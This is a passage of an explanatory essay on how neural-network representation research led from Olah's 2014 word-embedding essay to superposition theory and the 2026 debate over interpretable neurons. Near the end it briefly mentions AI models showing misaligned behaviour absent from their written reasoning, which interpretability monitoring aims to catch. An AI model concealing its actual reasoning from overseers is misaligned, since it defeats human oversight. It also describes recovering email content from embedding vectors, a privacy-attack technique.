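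There is also some evidence for shared directions. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that directions between items are substantially alike across 44 image and text encoders, even where the items' positions differ. This is closer to Olah's example of the gender difference, since analogies depend on directions rather than positions.

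But similarity between models doesn't have to come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated, so the exact numbers are hard to interpret, but they show why a high score for trained models isn't enough to conclude that the similarity was learned.

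### Merging words into sentences

The network that Olah uses to explain W takes exactly five words, but sentences vary in length. Adding up or averaging the word vectors, as Zou and colleagues did for phrases, gives a single vector for any number of words but ignores their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector.

Olah turns to a module from Bottou, called A, which merges two vectors into one of the same length. In its simplest form,

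A(x, y) = tanh(M[x; y] + c).

Here [x; y] is the two vectors joined end to end, M is a matrix of weights, c is another list of weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The order of the vectors matters because M multiplies the first and second by different weights. For example, if each vector is a single number and A(x, y) = tanh(0.8x + 0.2y), merging 1 with 0 gives 0.66, but merging 0 with 1 gives 0.20.

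Since the output is as long as a word vector, A can take it as input again. Olah divides his example sentence into ((the cat) (sat (on (the mat)))), which takes five merges:

1. p = A(the, cat)
2. q = A(the, mat)
3. r = A(on, q)
4. s = A(sat, r)
5. sentence = A(p, s)

This is a recursive neural network. All five steps use the same weights, so a longer sentence needs more merges but no new parameters. Olah's example of its success is sentiment analysis, predicting whether a sentence is positive or negative. The Stanford NLP Group's *Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing* also lists parsing, paraphrase detection and translation among the uses the group explored.

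A tree network needs a tree to tell it which words and phrases to merge. *Learning Continuous Phrase Representations and Syntactic Parsing with Recursive Neural Networks* (Socher, Manning and Ng, 2010) describes a network designed to find the tree and the phrase vectors together. But the models examined in *Quantifying the vanishing gradient and long distance dependency problem* (Le and Zuidema, 2016) take the tree from a separate parser, whose mistakes then affect every later merge. The vanishing gradient is another difficulty. "Mat" goes through four merges before it reaches the sentence vector, so the training signal has to travel back through all four, and it can shrink at each one until it hardly changes the earlier steps.

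A recurrent network needs no parser because it always merges its running result with the next word, as in (((((the cat) sat) on) the) mat). *Lecture Notes* (Chaubard and Socher, 2015) treats recurrent networks as a special case of recursive ones. The chain can be longer than the path through a tree, so the signal can still shrink, but the network preserves word order and works on any text. *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?* (Li, Luong and colleagues, 2015) asked whether the extra structure was needed. NVIDIA's *Recursive Neural Networks with PyTorch* later described most language models as treating text as a flat sequence. Today's large language models also work without a supplied tree, and their attention heads can move information directly between distant words.

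Averaging vectors still loses word order, but order matters far less for identifying a text's topic than for identifying who did what to whom. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah maps Wikipedia articles using vectors that mostly reflect which words each article contains. Articles on sports, music, films and species form separate regions, with smaller clusters for individual sports.

### From a vector back to a sentence

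Olah also hoped for a module D that would undo A. It would split a sentence vector into two parts, then keep splitting those until it reached words. The result would only need to mean roughly the same as the original. If English and French sentences shared a space, A could merge an English sentence into a vector and a French version of D could unpack it into a translation. Olah warns that this is extremely difficult. One reason is probably that a vector of fixed length has to hold sentences of any length.

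Olah saw a promising start in the work of Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues (2014), whose network encodes an English phrase as a vector and decodes it into French. Later that year, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues did the same for whole sentences with two recurrent networks, neither of which used a tree. One read the English word by word, and the other produced the French from the resulting vector.

In January 2015, Olah published a map of these sentence vectors and was surprised to find that sentences with the same first word mostly formed a cluster, sometimes with smaller clusters for the second word. He suggested two explanations. He had recorded the vector just as the network was about to produce the first French word, so it may have emphasised what was needed at that moment. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, because each later one can build on the French words before it. The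 map only shows which vectors are close together, so smaller differences between them could still encode the rest of the sentence. The vectors must have contained some of that information for the second network to translate it.

Researchers can now recover a good deal of text from a vector. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from the energy company Enron, after translating the vectors into the space of a known encoder. For some pairs of encoders, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. Revealing some information is a much lower standard than recovering the wording, though translation makes the task harder than working with the original vectors. An email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as "The upcoming expense statement from" and a garbled date, which kept the subject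 but lost the fact that the report was ready for approval.

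## How did interpretability research take up the study of representations?

In *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, Olah uses representations to explain why neural networks work. In his other writing, he mostly studies representations to find out what a particular network has learned. That became the central question of his later career in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained network.

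### Looking inside small and large networks

Olah began with networks small enough to draw. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), posted three months before the July essay, he treats the output of each layer as a new representation and follows how the layers stretch and squash the data. In one example, a disc of red points lies inside a ring of blue points. The network's last step separates the colours with a straight line, so the earlier layers have to move the disc out of the ring. Olah proves that no number of two-neuron tanh layers can do this. Each layer either bends the plane without tearing or folding it, which leaves the disc surrounded, or flattens it, which mixes the colours. His two-neuron network reached only about 80% accuracy. A layer with three neurons can lift the disc out of the plane.

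The same thing happens with points on a line. Suppose those between −1/3 and 1/3 are red, and those further out than 2/3 on either side are blue. No single point on the line separates the two colors. If one neuron fires above −1/2 and another above 1/2, the blue points on the left become (0, 0), the red points (1, 0) and the blue points on the right (1, 1). A straight line can now separate red from blue. In a footnote, Olah calls word embeddings perhaps the most fascinating representations, and credits Mikolov, Joseph Turian and Richard Socher.

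Layers with hundreds of neurons are impossible to draw directly. In *Visualizing Representations* (January 2015), Olah used dimensionality reduction, which places high-dimensional points on a page while trying to preserve properties such as which points are close together. He cites the July 2014 essay twice, for word embeddings and for their directions, but now says he wants to understand how deep networks work internally. For example, he maps images of handwritten digits, first as 784 raw pixel values and then as the outputs of a hidden layer with 100 neurons. The ten digits, tangled together in the first map, are much better separated in the second.

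Olah also used the gender difference to compare other words. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, he looked for the words furthest along the direction from "woman" to "man". Words at the "man" end tended to concern the military, leadership and sport, while those at the "woman" end concerned reproduction, romance and healthcare. He thought this reflected the culture that produced the text, but warned that the results depend on the text and the model.

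Olah then compared whole networks. Two networks can differ only in the order of their neurons or in a rotation of their vectors, and these differences didn't matter for his purpose. Neither one changes the distances between data points, so he listed those distances for each network and used the lists to make a map in which each point is a network. Later tests of whether networks share a geometry start from a similar idea.

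In September 2015 Olah published "Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming", the sequel he had promised in the July essay. He describes a "representations narrative" as one of three competing ways to understand deep learning, alongside one from neuroscience and one from probability theory. He proposes treating layers as functions in a computer program and representations as data types, since each layer has to produce output in a form the next can use. He calls the idea speculative.

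### Features and circuits

By 2020 Olah was working on much smaller parts of a network. "Zoom In", which he wrote with Nick Cammarata and four others, studies features and the circuits that compute them in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One such feature is a curve at a certain angle. The paper presents its three main claims as speculative. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

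In one circuit, a neuron that detects car windows excites a car neuron when windows appear near the top of its field of view, and a neuron that detects wheels excites it when wheels appear near the bottom. The weights can be read almost as instructions for assembling a car. The team also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how the trained one worked. This is a stricter test of an explanation than a map is, because a detector built from a wrong account would probably fail.

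Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, didn't correspond to a single feature. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In another case, the network seemed to have a neuron just for cars in one layer, then to spread the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Olah and his colleagues suggested that this was due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

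### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed this suggestion into a theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Olah, by then at Anthropic, proposed the model they study and wrote most of the first draft. They list word embeddings first among the observations behind their view, citing Mikolov's analogies and referring readers to Levy and Goldberg's paper on word counts.

Their starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. Suppose feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and has direction W₁, feature 2 has strength x₂ and direction W₂, and so on. The network's vector is then

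v = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Exact analogies such as queen − king = woman − man follow from the formula if the words in each pair differ only in gender. Only the step from features to the vector has to be linear. The earlier step of computing the features can be nonlinear, as it certainly is for detecting a dog in an image.

"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues use it to mean a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, a working definition they admit is slightly circular. They reject "any function of the input" because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also reject "anything people can understand" because a network might learn something useful that people don't yet understand.

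They give three reasons to expect linear representations. A neuron that compares its input with a template naturally fires more strongly when the match is closer. The next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, because each of its neurons first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear representations may also help a network generalise, an argument they credit especially to Bengio.

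This last argument resembles the one in the 2014 essay but covers more cases. Olah's hundred thousand sentences depend on swapping words whose vectors are close together, while directions can also connect words whose vectors are far apart. If a layer learns from "dogs" that the plural direction goes with "are" instead of "is", the same weights work for "senators", although the two words have little else in common. A weighted sum of twenty independent yes-or-no features can cover about a million combinations with twenty weights and a constant, but only if each feature has the same effect regardless of the others.

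Directions don't have to line up with single numbers in the vector. One could multiply every vector in a word embedding by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights. The network's outputs would be identical, but the individual numbers would all mean something different. So there is no reason to study the fifth number of a word vector, and researchers look for differences like woman − man instead. Each neuron, however, passes its own sum through a fixed function, which makes its direction special and can encourage features to line up with it.

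### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition seems impossible at first, since only two directions in a plane can be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues tested it with a network that squeezes a list of artificial features x into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on some features count more than errors on others.

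How many of five features the network stores in two dimensions depends on how often the features are present. When they are always present, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

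The opposite pairs show why this works. In one such pair, the first feature points to (1, 0) and the second to (−1, 0). If only the first is present, with strength 0.8, the network stores (0.8, 0). The reading along the first direction is 0.8 and the reading along the second is −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0, so both results are correct. If the second is also present, with strength 0.5, the network stores (0.3, 0) and the results are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature is independently present 20% of the time, they occur together only 4% of the time. In the pentagon, a feature present alone also produces a false reading along each neighbouring direction, equal to about 0.31 of its strength if the directions have length 1. A negative constant in b can remove small errors like this.

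A space with many dimensions has room for an exponentially large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Interference sets a much lower limit. Using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero data from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues find that m dimensions can hold n features only if m is at least on the order of

n × p × log(1/p),

where p is the share of the time that a feature is present. For a given p, doubling the dimensions only doubles the limit on features. Rarity helps more: if features are present 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the limit rises by a factor of nearly seven.

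Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated some of the main experiments and got similar results, so the toy results are solid. But the features were artificial and independent, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. They expected superposition itself to carry over, but were much less sure about shapes like the pentagon.

### What does "linear" mean?

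In 2023, Kiho Park and colleagues separated three claims that researchers had been making when they called representations linear: that the difference between paired words such as "king" and "queen" has a constant direction, that a weighted sum is enough to detect a feature, and that adding a vector changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. One of these doesn't guarantee the others. Park and colleagues showed how to connect them by measuring angles so that concepts which can vary independently are perpendicular. The way of measuring has to be chosen because changing the vectors with the matrix M and undoing the change later alters the angles but not the outputs. Ordinary cosine similarity, the usual measure for word analogies, therefore has no special status in a language model.

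Joshua Engels and colleagues objected in 2024 that some features need more than one dimension. They found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which they use to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. On an evenly spaced circle, moving forward one day is a turn of about 51 degrees and Sunday is next to Monday, whereas a single direction running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart. When the researchers changed the position on the circle, the models' answers changed accordingly, which showed that the models were using the circle.

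Olah replied that linearity means features add together and become stronger by scaling, and that a feature with several dimensions can do both. Engels and colleagues later changed their title, which had claimed that some features are not linear, to claim that some are not "one-dimensionally linear". The circle shows that not every feature is a single direction, but it is consistent with representations being sums of features, some of which are planes instead of lines.

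Lewis Smith raised a broader objection, also in 2024. He argued that finding many features that correspond to directions doesn't establish that a network consists only of such features and the connections between them, a claim he calls the strong feature hypothesis. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a chess program tends to bring its queen out early although no part of it represents a rule to do so. Elhage and colleagues expect linear features to be widespread but don't claim that networks contain nothing else. However, they hope to rule out dangerous features by listing every feature in a model, and that would require something close to the strong hypothesis to be true.

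Detecting a feature with a weighted sum also doesn't prove that the network adds that feature as a separate component. Suppose a network represents animals only by attributes such as size, wildness and diet. A weighted sum might still pick out lions because their combination of attributes is unusual. Adding a "lion" direction to the formula would count the same information twice.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition for a similar reason. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways they can arise without superposition. The simplest is a rotation. If two neurons store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions without interfering.

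### The return to single neurons

After "Zoom In" and *Toy Models of Superposition*, many researchers stopped studying neurons directly. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the move away from neurons had been mostly unnecessary and that he and Olah had misread the original evidence.

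Olah now says that no later part of InceptionV1 uses the combination of dog neurons that had seemed to contain a hidden car feature. He describes the case as ordinary generalisation, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons use a feature hidden this way. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, also gives his new explanation of a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which is that it detects a V shape found in both.

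Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of the new version's. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This last result is his best evidence, because under superposition smaller versions should have more neurons that mix unrelated things.

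For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the figure also depends on how one treats weak activity and what one considers a single job. He explains many odd combinations as offshoots that grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

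Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on another Qwen model, a mixture of experts that sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The team also acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

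Others had independently reached related conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it contributes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though this doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

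Critics question how much this explains. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since one can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

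inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. The measure was how many neurons a model has to keep for each token, a word or piece of a word, if its error may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion and still leave more to read. The test doesn't measure whether each neuron has one meaning. A labelling study of the 90% claim is planned.

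Clean neurons wouldn't remove superposition from the rest of the network either. In a language model, each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to a running total that passes from layer to layer. This sum has the form of a linear representation, with neurons as the features. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, but the running total has only 4,096 numbers, so the neurons' contributions must overlap unless they share a few thousand directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from this problem. Even when the features are perfectly identified, the limited size of the running total can create apparent links between features that never occur together, and these links may be useless or harmful to the model.

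The research can have practical uses before that question is answered. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of decomposing models completely, towards work such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning.

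### Continuity and influence

The connection between the 2014 essay and *Toy Models of Superposition* is well documented in Olah's own work. He cited the essay in 2015 when he proposed inspecting representations, and *Toy Models of Superposition* used the "queen" example again in 2022 as evidence that features are directions. Two people he thanked in April 2014 for comments on his post about topology also went on to co-write interpretability papers. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

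The essay's influence on other researchers is harder to show, because they could have taken its main ideas from other sources. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family trees and found that its hidden neurons came to represent properties such as generation and nationality, which the input didn't state. Bengio and colleagues had made the generalisation argument by 2003, and Mikolov and colleagues published the word analogies in 2013. Tigges and colleagues trace the study of individual neurons in deep networks back to work from 2012, two years before the essay.

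The older term "distributed representation" covers two ideas that later work had to separate. A network could represent sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, in two ways. It could use four shape neurons and four colour neurons, so that it learns each property once and reuses it. Or it could give each object its own on-off pattern across four neurons, which takes fewer neurons but makes it hard to represent two objects at once. Elhage and colleagues think that Bengio mainly meant the first idea in his influential early work. The 2014 essay also relies on the first. Superposition belongs with the second, and the idea came from the polysemantic neurons described in "Zoom In".

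There is direct evidence that Olah's later papers influenced the field. Shone and Dunlap cite both "Zoom In" and *Toy Models of Superposition* among the work that led the field to move away from neurons, and Cammarata writes that the evidence for superposition convinced much of the field, including him. A university catalogue of teaching materials lists the 2014 essay, which is evidence that it has been used to explain these ideas to newcomers.
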